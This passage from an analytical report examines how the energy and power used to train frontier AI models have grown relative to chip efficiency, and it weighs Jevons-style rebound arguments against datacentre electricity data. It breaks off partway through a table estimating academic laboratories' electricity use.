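A training run uses 24 GWh whether it draws 10 megawatts for 100 days or 5 megawatts for 200 days. The longer run needs half as many chips and a smaller grid connection, but it saves only the small amount of energy that the chips in the shorter run would have used while waiting for each other.

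The 4-fold increase in run length therefore belongs in the calculation for power but not for energy. Without it, the gains over ten years multiply to 96-fold instead of 384-fold, or 1.58-fold a year. Compute grew 4-fold a year, so energy grew about 2.5-fold a year (4 divided by 1.58). Over the ten years, power grew about 2,700-fold on these figures and energy about 11,000-fold.

The table repeats the calculation with other published rates. In each row, energy is compute divided by efficiency, and power is energy divided by run length.

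| Yearly growth | Compute | Efficiency | Run length | Power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models over ten years (Epoch AI) | 4× | 1.58× | 1.15× | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| EPRI's worked example | 4× | 1.40× | 1.26× | 2.3× | 2.9× |
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5× | 1.40× | 1.40× | 2.6× | 3.6× |
| From GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 4.2× | 1.43× | | | 3.0× |

The third row combines Epoch AI's rate for compute with its finding that training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. The last row comes from the worked runs, and its efficiency figure includes changes in utilisation and overheads. In all four rows, the energy used by the largest runs doubles every six to nine months, while the efficiency of leading chips takes about two years to double.

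Run length cannot keep growing at this pace. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a company that starts later with better ones can overtake a run that lasts too long. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects frontier training to reach that length around May 2027, though its range extends from August 2025 to September 2029. GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.1 model each took about 90 to 100 days to train, and Falcon-180B took 180 days, the longest disclosed run among recent large models. Once runs stop getting longer, their power draw has to grow as fast as their energy use.

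### The wider sample of Morand and colleagues

The figures so far cover the largest models. Morand and colleagues used Epoch AI's database of notable models to estimate the training energy of 234 models, large and small, released between 2013 and 2025. They needed each model's GPU-hours, which they could find in two ways.

Morand and colleagues multiplied the number of chips by the training time for the 131 models whose developers had disclosed both. For another 103, they divided the number of operations by the chip's peak speed and then by 0.27, to allow for utilisation.

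Morand and colleagues derived the utilisation figure of about 27% by comparing the two methods on models that had both kinds of data. They started with 119 models and removed 19 whose implied utilisation was below 10% or above 100%. Many of these were fine-tuned models whose database entries also included the original training. Among the remaining 100, utilisation was about the same for small and large runs.

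The average utilisation is uncertain. It excludes every model outside the range of 10% to 100%, so it had to fall within that range. Epoch AI also sometimes calculates a model's operations from its chips, its training time and an assumed utilisation, so for those models the comparison partly reproduces that assumption. However, Morand and colleagues reached the same conclusions about the trend when they used other values. Average training time rose by about 10% with a utilisation of 20% and fell by about 17% with 35%.

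GPU-hours were converted into energy by assuming that GPUs and CPUs ran at their full rated power, then multiplying by a PUE that fell from 1.75 in 2010 to 1.2 from 2018 onwards.

Training energy rose exponentially even though developers moved to more efficient cards. Models trained on more efficient cards used more energy in total, but time explains much of this correlation, since newer cards are more efficient and newer models are larger.

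Morand and colleagues also looked for gains from better software. They divided each model's training operations by its number of parameters and found that the ratio stayed level or rose, which they took as a sign that demand for better models had outweighed software gains. This is a weak test because the ratio mostly measures how much text a model was trained on, and training on more text can be an efficient way to improve a model. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. The ratio is 1.8 trillion for GPT-3 and 94 trillion for the largest Llama 3.1 model, because Meta used about 50 times as much text.

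Morand and colleagues also estimated the emissions from making the hardware. For GPT-4, manufacturing accounted for 3.3 of about 15 thousand tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. Across all the models, manufacturing's share of emissions ranged from 12% to 58%, with a median of 23%, and it accounted for nearly all the metal depletion. When they recalculated the emissions of models released since 2019 as if electricity had become 25% cleaner every year, emissions still rose.

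### How fast energy grew in the wider sample

Morand and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's training energy. The line rises by 0.000858 a day, or 0.313 a year. They do not state the base of this logarithm, but their 27% utilisation figure comes from a natural logarithm (e^−1.3 = 0.27). If this one is also natural, training energy grew by 37% a year (e^0.313 = 1.37) and doubled every 2.2 years.

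Base ten seems more likely for the energy line, in which case energy grew by a factor of 10^0.313 = 2.06 a year. Two other results are hard to square with 37%:

- Epoch AI found that the power draw of all notable models, from the same database, grew 1.8 times a year. Their training runs also became longer, so their energy should have grown faster than their power.
- At 37% growth, making electricity 25% cleaner every year would almost cancel the rise in emissions from electricity (1.37 × 0.75 = 1.03). Morand and colleagues found that it made little difference to the trend.

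On either reading, the growth is slower than the 2.5 to 3.6 times a year at the frontier, mainly because the wider sample includes many models that a few GPUs can train, while a frontier series follows only the biggest runs of each period. Epoch AI's database includes 2024 models that drew less than a kilowatt in training as well as Llama 3.1, which drew 22 megawatts. The wider sample also has 30 models adapted from existing ones, for which Morand and colleagues counted only the energy of the adaptation.

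The statistical method may lower the estimated rate further because it gives less weight to observations from periods when energy use varies more. Those are the more recent periods, which include the largest runs. Release date explains only 32% of the variation in energy, so it is a poor predictor of how much energy a model's training took.

### The machines that do the training

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on about 500 clusters that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted trends to 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up.

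| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 2.5× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× |
| Power needed | 2.0× |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× |

An efficiency gain of 1.34 times a year means a system of fixed speed needs about 25% less power each year. Almost all of this gain came from newer chips, because the buildings were already fairly efficient. But companies made their systems 2.5 times as fast each year, so power needs roughly doubled annually. Google's TPU pods followed the same pattern.

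Comparing only the first and last machines in the series gives a smaller gain in efficiency than the fitted trend. Summit, a US government machine that led in January 2019, had 27,648 V100s and needed 13 megawatts. xAI's Colossus, which led in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts. Colossus was about 58 times as fast and used 23 times the power, a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, or 16% a year. A trend fitted to many systems is a better guide than two machines, but Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so a few missing systems could change the result.

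These figures give a site's peak power needs, not the power a training run draws. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed. Companies use the rest for experiments, smaller models and serving users. The study is therefore independent evidence of the growth in power, but it does not directly measure training energy.

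More recent data suggest that growth has not slowed. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for computing power capacity at a single datacentre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a 2.3-fold increase each year.

### Missing data from closed laboratories

Most developers don't publish the data needed for these calculations. Of the 897 models in the version of the database Morand and colleagues used, only 15% had both a training time and a chip count, and half had an estimate of training operations. Epoch AI's power trend for frontier models is based on 45 models.

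The estimates can be far off. Epoch AI considers the records it labels "confident" accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30.

Even a large error in Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would not reverse the trend at the frontier. Training energy rose about 256-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, or 3.0-fold a year. If the estimate were three times too high, energy would have grown 2.4-fold a year, and if it were three times too low, 3.7-fold. The estimate would have to be about 256 times too high for efficiency to have kept up with scale.

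A bigger problem is that the best-documented large runs may not be typical of the leading laboratories. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's estimates, puts GPT-5 at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is only three times the figure for GPT-4 and a sixth of that for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. GPT-5 would have used about 39 GWh at Grok 4's energy per operation (1.2 times GPT-4's energy), or about 69 GWh at GPT-4's lower utilisation (2.1 times). If the estimate of operations is right, better chips came close to offsetting the growth in scale between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which was released more than two years later. The trend at the frontier is an average over developers, some of whom scale up their training runs much faster than others.

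### Rated power and real draw

Many energy estimates rely on rated power because nobody can measure a training run's power use after it has ended. Meta, for example, estimates the emissions of its Llama models from GPU-hours and the chips' rated power.

Newkirk and colleagues found average errors of 27% and 37% in such estimates. Errors of this size matter for a single run but hardly affect the trend, because at growth of 2.5 times a year, energy use rises by 30% in about three and a half months. An error that is the same for every model leaves the growth rate unchanged. Only an error that grows or shrinks over the years could distort it, for example if developers had steadily improved utilisation while researchers went on assuming it was 27%.

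Newkirk and colleagues' measurements also support the estimate for Grok 4. The busiest server they studied drew 974 watts per H100. Multiplying that by 246 million H100-hours and by 1.2 for building overhead gives 288 GWh, about 7% below Epoch AI's 310 GWh. A lower figure is expected because Epoch AI also counts the network equipment between servers. This comparison checks the power per chip but not the number of hours, which is the weaker part of the estimate.

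### Energy for a fixed capability

These comparisons count operations, but developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer of them. According to EPRI, better algorithms have cut the compute a language model needs for a given result to about a third each year over the past decade. Epoch AI gives the same central estimate, with a range from a half to a sixth.

These savings multiply with those from better chips. If the operations needed fall 3-fold a year and the energy per operation falls 1.4-fold, the energy needed to reach a given level of ability falls about 4.2-fold a year. Training GPT-3 took about 1.2 GWh in 2020. At that rate, training a model of the same ability five years later would take about 900 kWh (1.2 million kWh ÷ 4.2⁵), roughly a month's electricity for an American home.

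That figure is only a rough guide, because small differences in the rate compound quickly. The low end of Epoch AI's range gives about 7,000 kWh, and the high end about 30 kWh. An average rate over many models also may not apply equally to every skill of a particular model.

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 five months after the largest Llama 3.1 model, and according to EPRI it matched or surpassed that model on benchmarks with about 10% of the training compute. The Llama 3.1 run lasted about 90 days and drew 22 megawatts at its peak, so it used roughly 36 GWh if its average draw was three-quarters of peak. At the same energy per operation, DeepSeek-V3 would have needed less than 4 GWh. Benchmarks cover only part of what a model can do, so the two may not be equal in every respect.

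Whether efficiency has kept up depends on what is held fixed. The energy needed for a fixed number of operations has fallen by about 30% a year, and the energy needed to reach a fixed level of ability by perhaps 75%. Ostrovsky notes that larger models have outweighed both savings. Each year, frontier developers increased the number of operations more than fourfold, while better algorithms made each operation about three times as effective. They used both gains to train more capable models, and the energy per run kept rising.

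## Does better efficiency cause larger training runs?

Energy per training run has risen while energy per operation has fallen. Demand for computing may have grown for reasons unrelated to efficiency, and faster than engineers could improve the chips. In that case, better chips keep electricity use below what it would otherwise have been. But better chips may instead have caused the rise, by making arithmetic cheap enough that larger runs were worth paying for, in which case improving them increases electricity use.

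The history of past training runs cannot show by itself whether better efficiency causes larger ones. Answering that also requires guessing how large runs would have become if chips had stopped improving in, say, 2020 and developers had trained whatever they still thought worthwhile.

### How economists measure rebound

The rebound effect is the part of an expected energy saving that extra use cancels:

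rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a laboratory uses 100 GWh a year for training, and new chips double its efficiency. The same work would now take 50 GWh, an expected saving of 50 GWh. If the laboratory does four times as much work instead, it uses 200 GWh. Its actual saving is −100 GWh, and the rebound is 1 − (−100 ÷ 50) = 3, or 300%. A rebound above 100% means that energy use has risen, which economists call backfire, as *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) explains.

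This calculation assumes that the new chips caused all the extra work. Suppose the laboratory had planned to triple its training anyway. That training would have used 300 GWh on the old chips, so the expected saving is 150 GWh and the actual saving is 100 GWh. The rebound is then only 33%, although electricity use still rises from 100 to 200 GWh.

A simple before-and-after comparison gives absurd estimates of the rebound effect for real training runs. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, energy per operation fell about sixfold and energy per run rose about 260-fold, which implies a rebound of roughly 31,000%. This calculation attributes all the growth in energy per run to more efficient chips, ignoring everything else that happened in AI over those five years, including the success of ChatGPT.

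### Jevons and coal

The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that using coal more efficiently causes backfire. Steam engines had become more efficient, and Britain was burning more coal. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes him calling it "a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically reduces consumption, and writing that "the very contrary is the truth".

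Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, describe two effects of a more efficient engine. The engine burns less coal for each unit of output. It also makes factory goods, textiles and transport cheaper, so people buy more of them and engines do more work. Coal use rises only if the second effect is larger.

Khazzoom and Brookes revived the argument for modern energy policy from 1980 onwards. Economists still disagree about how often backfire happens. According to *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016), Jevons, Khazzoom and Brookes thought it inevitable, while some authors deny it altogether. The paper calls backfire at least a reasonable hypothesis.

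### The argument applied to training

For training runs the argument needs three premises:

1. More efficient chips make operations cheaper.
2. Developers buy more operations when operations are cheaper.
3. The extra operations use more energy than the better chips save.

**Cheaper operations.** Better efficiency does make each operation cheaper, but electricity is a small part of the price. Eight H100s with their server cost about $250,000 in 2024, or $31,000 per chip. On Epoch AI's assumptions for Grok 4, each chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts on average, including its share of the other equipment and the building. At an assumed 8 cents per kWh, that is about $900 a year, or $4,500 over five years. Electricity is therefore about an eighth of the combined cost of hardware and electricity, and doubling efficiency with nothing else changed would make an operation only about 6% cheaper. Ostrovsky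 also describes energy costs as small relative to hardware costs.

Computing on new chips is cheaper mainly because they do more operations per dollar of purchase price. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figure of 37% annual growth in operations per dollar. Developers would respond to that fall in price even if the chips used as much energy per operation as before. The two effects are hard to separate in practice, because shorter number formats and matrix instructions improve both operations per dollar and operations per joule.

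**Buying more.** The second premise depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Hull and Sattath show why, when electricity is the only cost, better efficiency raises energy use if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. If better efficiency halves the price and the elasticity is 1.2, customers buy 2.3 times as much computation and energy use rises by 15%. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and energy use falls by 29%.

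Nobody seems to have measured this elasticity for AI training. Hull and Sattath found no estimate for matrix multiplication, and the nearest substitutes they list come from rented cloud computers. One study put it at 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud in 2013. Of two more recent studies, one put it between 0.63 and 0.94 for most customers, and the other at about 0.5.

Evidence on the use of finished models is similarly mixed. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. Demand was inelastic overall, but customers found so many new tasks for some very cheap models that total use rose sharply.

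Known price changes explain little of the growth in training compute. If operations per dollar rise 37% a year and the elasticity of demand is 1.2, the highest of the cloud estimates, developers buy 46% more operations each year. If chips also become 40% more efficient each year, the developers' energy use rises by about 4% a year. But the compute behind frontier language models grew fivefold a year, and falling hardware prices alone could explain that only if the elasticity were about 5.

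Better algorithms are a stronger candidate. Each year they cut the operations needed for a given result to about a third. Combined with a 1.37-fold gain in operations per dollar, this means a dollar buys about 4.1 times as much useful training as a year earlier (1.37 × 3). Useful training grew about 15-fold (5 × 3). An elasticity of 1.9 would explain that growth, and it is above every cloud estimate, but not far above. If a Jevons effect exists in AI training, it is therefore probably due more to software than to chips.

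### Other reasons for bigger budgets

Budgets have reasons to grow besides better efficiency. Ostrovsky reports that the revenue of the fastest-growing frontier company has risen about tenfold a year. In February 2026, large cloud companies were close to spending $700 billion a year on equipment and buildings, according to Gerut (2026), and Nvidia's Jensen Huang defended the pace by arguing that computing capacity produces revenue. Companies' share of the computing power of AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Firms that compete for customers have a reason to train bigger models than their rivals, whatever chips cost.

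In Pilz and colleagues' data, the speed of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and their hardware cost by a factor of 1.9. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth in speed came from spending more and 30% from getting more speed for each dollar.

That split doesn't rule out the "because" claim. When demand is elastic, a fall in price raises total spending, so cheaper chips could also have caused some of the spending. Morand and colleagues found a correlation between efficient chips and high training energy, which they fairly describe as "consistent with rebound effect". But both would have risen over time with or without a causal connection, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

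### What a profit-seeking developer would do

Hao and Merrill study the question theoretically. They consider a company that chooses the size of its language model and the amount of training text to maximise profit. A better model attracts more customers, but a larger one costs more to train and run. Hao and Merrill measure hardware efficiency in operations per dollar.

Whether better efficiency causes larger training runs depends on whether the company can get more text. If it can, and demand grows with the logarithm of quality (the case Hao and Merrill treat as a reasonable default), doubling operations per dollar at most doubles both the best model size and the best amount of text. Training then takes up to four times as many operations and costs up to twice as much. If text has run out, the best model size does not depend on hardware, so the company does the same training for half the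 money.

The table extends this to energy, assuming that operations per dollar and operations per joule both double.

| What sets the size of the run | Operations | Energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target model, or a fixed supply of text | same | half | 0% |
| A fixed budget in dollars | 2× | same | 100% |
| A fixed power supply | 2× | same | 100% |
| Profit, with unlimited text (upper limit) | 4× | 2× | 300% |

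In Hao and Merrill's default case, profit can justify growth in training operations of up to 5.6-fold a year (3 × 1.37²), which is more than the actual growth of 5-fold a year. They conclude that training compute is growing faster than profit can justify because they compare the growth in operations with the limit on growth in spending, 4.1-fold a year.

In the same model, if algorithms kept improving but hardware did not, operations and energy use could each still grow threefold a year. If hardware improved too, operations could grow 5.6-fold a year and energy use about fourfold (5.6 ÷ 1.4). Better chips therefore raise energy use in this model, but most of the growth would happen without them. These figures are upper limits for a company with no competitors, whereas AI companies compete with one another.

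### When power is the limit

A datacentre's grid connection has a fixed capacity. A one-gigawatt site that uses 400 megawatts for its GPUs, in line with Epoch AI's figure of 40%, could run about 570,000 H100s or 360,000 B300s. The B300s would do 45% more BF16 arithmetic, while the site would use the same electricity, about 8.8 billion kWh a year at full load.

The rebound here is 100% regardless of the elasticity of demand, as long as the owner has work for the extra capacity. A given model finishes training sooner, and the owner starts the next job. In this case, better chips cause larger training runs but no extra energy use.

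Chip buyers and sellers increasingly focus on performance per watt. Jouppi and colleagues write that designers at Google now value it above performance per dollar of total cost, because new datacentres struggle to get enough electricity. Huang told investors in November 2025 that "you still only have one gigawatt of power in a one-gigawatt datacentre", Computer Weekly reported. He argued that performance per watt therefore determines the owner's revenue.

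Analysts disagree about how tightly power limits the industry as a whole. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the most binding limit on American computing capacity. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky reasons that a company able to pay for the chips can usually pay for the power too. xAI brought a 140-megawatt datacentre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines.

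The two views fit different periods. The limit holds for one site over a year or two, but companies keep building new sites, and the record for a single datacentre's power capacity has been doubling every ten months. Over that longer period, efficiency could still raise energy use. If a more efficient chip lets a company earn more from each megawatt, the company will pay more for additional power. This is Jevons's argument about steam engines applied to datacentres, and nobody has measured how strong the effect is.

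The supply of chips may also limit training runs. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August 2026 that a shortage of compute, rather than weak customer demand, was holding back the leading AI laboratories, Fortune (2026) reported. Nvidia sells the chips and invests in some of those laboratories, so it has an interest in promoting this view. If Kress is right, developers run every chip they can get, and electricity use depends on the number of chips and the power each one draws. The B300 draws 57% more power than the H100.

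### The forecast that emissions would shrink

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known case for optimism. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, they predicted that carbon emissions from training would level off and then fall within the decade if the whole field adopted four practices.

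| Practice | What it reduces | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an efficient model design | Operations | 5–10 |
| Use chips built for machine learning | Energy per operation | 2–5 |
| Train in large cloud datacentres | Cooling and electrical losses | 1.4–2 |
| Train where electricity is clean | Emissions per kWh | 5–10 |

Multiplied together, the savings in the first three rows cut energy use by a factor of up to 100, and all four cut emissions by a factor of up to 1,000. As an example, Patterson and colleagues compared training the original transformer on P100s in an average datacentre in 2017 with training Primer, an equally good model, on Google's TPU v4 four years later. Energy use fell 83-fold and emissions 747-fold.

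They also published figures that no large cloud company had released before. During one week in April of each year from 2019 to 2021, machine learning accounted for 70–80% of Google's floating-point operations but only 10–15% of its energy use. They suggested that budgets might partly explain this, since spending limits encourage people to use computers efficiently.

Some past estimates of computing's energy use and emissions have been far too high. One study found that the world's datacentres used only 6% more energy in 2018 than in 2010, although their computing capacity had grown by 550%. Forecasters had expected energy use to rise by 70%. A widely cited 2019 study estimated that one search for a better AI model design emitted 284 tonnes, but according to Google's records it emitted 3.2 tonnes. The researchers had assumed older chips and an average datacentre, and had misunderstood how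 much computing the search needed.

The Google data are weaker evidence than they look. If the total grows, a steady share of it grows too, and the share could have risen by half, from 10% to 15%, without leaving the reported range. The data also cover only three weeks at one company, all before ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to the industry since then.

The forecast that total training emissions will fall by the end of the decade could still prove right, but the evidence so far is against it. Patterson and colleagues reported that training GLaM, Google's largest language model of 2021, took 0.004% of the company's yearly energy. Training Grok 4 took about 310 GWh, equal to 2% of Google's energy use in 2020. Total training emissions remain unknown because most developers don't publish theirs.

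Developers adopted most of the advice. They train on the latest accelerators in large, efficient buildings, and many use mixtures of experts. However, datacentre electricity did not become cleaner. Ostrovsky estimates that its non-renewable share rose from roughly 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026. Patterson and colleagues could reply that the field never met their condition, but even a full 1,000-fold saving would offset only a little over four years of growth in the operations used to train frontier language models, which increase about fivefold a year (5⁴ = 625).

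### Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford's reply

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) respond directly to the 2022 forecast in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*. They argue that a more efficient model does not imply lower total consumption, and that the opposite is "highly plausible". Strubell also led the 2019 study that Patterson and colleagues corrected.

Much of the evidence from Luccioni and colleagues is that efficiency and total use rose together. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though each generation was more efficient. Google's 2024 environmental report showed emissions 48% above their 2019 level, which the company blamed mainly on datacentre energy. Microsoft's emissions were up 29.1% since 2020. These figures cover whole companies, and they are as consistent with growth despite better efficiency as with growth because of it.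 Luccioni and colleagues concede that similar alarms about computing in the early 2000s proved false, and they join the critics in asking technology companies for better data.

Luccioni and colleagues make a wider point that is harder to dismiss. Patterson and colleagues counted the energy used to run and cool the machines, but cheaper AI also has effects elsewhere, such as people replacing their phones to get new AI features. Money saved in one place can also fund consumption in another, which no measurement of a training run would detect.

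Most responses have agreed with them. Tech Policy Press concluded that voluntary commitments by AI companies will not be enough. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that, if demand for computing is elastic, developers would probably reinvest even a further 10-fold gain in hardware efficiency and a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency. *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls the rebound effect one of the most empirically supported mechanisms of environmental harm from AI. That is too strong for training, because the best available elasticities come from rented cloud computers and most are below 1.

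Masley, in *Jevons' Paradox*, objects to treating the extra use as a loss. If cheaper AI leads people to use more of it, they presumably get something from it. This affects how much a rebound matters, but not how large it is. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) notes that Google reported a 33-fold fall in the energy used by a typical Gemini prompt in one year, but also warned that rising energy demand could make its emissions harder to cut.

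### Evidence that could separate the two claims

The most direct evidence would be developers' own plans, which companies have on record but do not publish. If a company set a run's budget in dollars or megawatts before choosing the chip, better efficiency allowed more operations but saved nothing. If it set the number of operations first, better efficiency reduced the money or power the run needed. If it raised its budget after seeing a new chip's price, that would be the best support yet for the claim that better efficiency causes larger runs.

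Researchers could also study events that changed which chips developers could get but not how promising AI seemed. Export restrictions are one example, and Luccioni and colleagues note that they leave some countries with less efficient hardware. If developers there used less energy for training than similar companies elsewhere, that would suggest that efficient chips increase energy use. If they used more energy for the same work, that would suggest that efficient chips reduce it. The comparison would have to account for large differences in algorithms and budgets.

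A cruder test is whether power grows fastest after the biggest efficiency gains, as it should if efficiency drives energy use. Google's TPU pods show the reverse. From 2021 to 2023, efficiency improved by 6% and the rated power of a pod grew 3.4-fold. From 2023 to 2025, efficiency improved 5.6-fold and rated power grew only 1.8-fold. Two steps at one company are thin evidence, and a pod rarely spends all its time on one training run, but the figures suggest that Google used the more efficient chip partly to limit the growth in power.

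## Research training within total electricity demand

If better chips lead to larger training runs, the effect on the power grid depends on how much electricity training uses. The best-known runs use a tiny share of the electricity that datacentres consume. Training Grok 4 took about 310 GWh, less than a thousandth of the 485 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is 1,000 GWh) that the world's datacentres used in 2025. Most of AI's electricity goes to experiments, running finished models and work outside the leading laboratories.

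### Datacentres and AI chips in 2025

The figure of 485 TWh comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy. Datacentres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). They used about 1.7% of the world's electricity, which totalled 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026).

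Electricity use at AI-focused datacentres grew much faster, by 50%, so a third of their 2025 use was new that year. All datacentres together added about 70 TWh, so unless use at other datacentres fell, AI-focused ones used at most about 210 TWh, or 44% of the datacentre total.

Epoch AI estimates power from the number of each type of AI chip that the main manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. It multiplies that number by the chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and electrical losses, so a 700-watt H100 counts as 1,750 watts. The total is about 30 gigawatts (GW). The 2.5 multiplier is based on a datacentre full of Blackwell racks, and it matches Epoch AI's finding that GPUs take about 40% of the power in AI datacentres (1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5).

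Drawing 30 GW all year would use 263 TWh, more than the IEA's growth rates imply for AI-focused sites. The estimates are compatible because 30 GW assumes that every chip runs at full power at once, and many were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were in operation. This unit counts each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100.

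The most detailed national figures are for the United States. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that American datacentres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They base the estimate on server shipments, the average power each type of server draws and the PUE of the buildings. They project that consumption will grow by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, to about 300 TWh.

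### How AI companies divide their computing

Before a model's final training run, developers run experiments at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Afterwards they run the finished model for users (inference). In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each used roughly a third of AI power.

Evidence from three companies suggests that final runs account for a smaller share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what the companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

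| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock market. The cost of their final runs is less certain because Denain and Wu had to estimate it. They divided each model's operations by the chips' speed and an assumed utilisation of 15–35% for most training, then multiplied the hours by an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, and would be about 12% without them.

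These are shares of spending, and the shares of energy probably differ. A rented GPU costs the same whether or not it is working, but it draws less power when idle, and GPUs are idle more often during experiments because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them. The ratio of experiment energy to final-run energy is therefore probably somewhat lower than the same ratio for spending.

Taken at face value, the table implies that research and development uses 4 to 10 times as much computing as the final runs alone. The upper figure cannot apply everywhere, because ten times Grok 4's 310 GWh is more than xAI's Colossus, which needed about 300 megawatts, could have used in a year. Either xAI put an unusually large share of its computing into Grok 4, or it used a lot of computing elsewhere, or the estimate for Grok 4 is too high.

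Another check is to compare the energy used to train GPT-5 with OpenAI's total electricity use in 2025. The company disclosed that its datacentre capacity rose from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If capacity averaged 1.25 GW over the year and ran at two-thirds load, OpenAI used about 7.3 TWh. Training GPT-5 took an estimated 39 to 69 GWh, based on its operation count, which would be between 0.5% and 1% of that total.

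Leading laboratories are also only part of the AI industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory) together probably used less than half. The remaining computing power runs recommendation systems such as the one behind Instagram's feed, models from smaller companies, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

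Multiplying these shares gives a rough upper estimate for frontier training in 2025, assuming that a given share of computing uses about the same share of electricity.

| | Share of the line above | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| All datacentres | | 485 TWh |
| AI-focused datacentres | up to 44% | 210 TWh |
| The five best-equipped developers | under half | 105 TWh |
| Their training and experiments | about two-thirds | 70 TWh |
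| Their final training runs | 10–23% | 7–16 TWh |

Final runs at the frontier would then use at most about 3% of datacentre electricity and under 0.1% of all electricity. Including experiments raises the share of datacentre electricity to about 14%. Smith and colleagues' model gives a similar result using a different method. It assigns about 35% of the power used by American AI servers in 2024 to training, based on figures from the market research firm Omdia. Applied to 210 TWh, that share is 74 TWh. Omdia divides power use only into training and inference, so most experiments probably count as training.

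### Agents that do research

A fourth use of computing, which barely existed two years ago, is running AI agents that write code, launch experiments and monitor training runs inside the laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. The median researcher used over $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used over $7,000. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this spending has been doubling roughly every month.

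No company has published how much electricity these agents use, but spending can indicate the scale. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $137 million a day. If 1,000 researchers each used $3,000 of inference a day at customer prices, they would account for about 2% of that. The real share would be lower because those prices include a profit margin. If their use doubled every month for three more months, the share would rise to around 18%, so an estimate made in August could be far too low by December.

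Agents also affect the other categories. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, although they also had more computing power. The electricity those experiments used counts as research and development, whether a person or an agent launched them.

A laboratory can quickly find other uses for spare chips. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Cutting one kind of training barely lowers a company's electricity use when other jobs are waiting, and the same is true of efficiency gains when the power supply is fixed.

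### A rough figure for academic laboratories

Nobody measures the electricity that universities use for machine learning, so the estimate below starts from the number of papers. Air Street Press counted about 44,000 papers in 2024 that named an Nvidia chip. Most authors don't name their hardware, so 100,000 projects a year is a reasonable middle value. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs per paper. The middle column assumes a 400-watt A100, 100 watts for its share of the server and a PUE of 1.4.

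| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects a year | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
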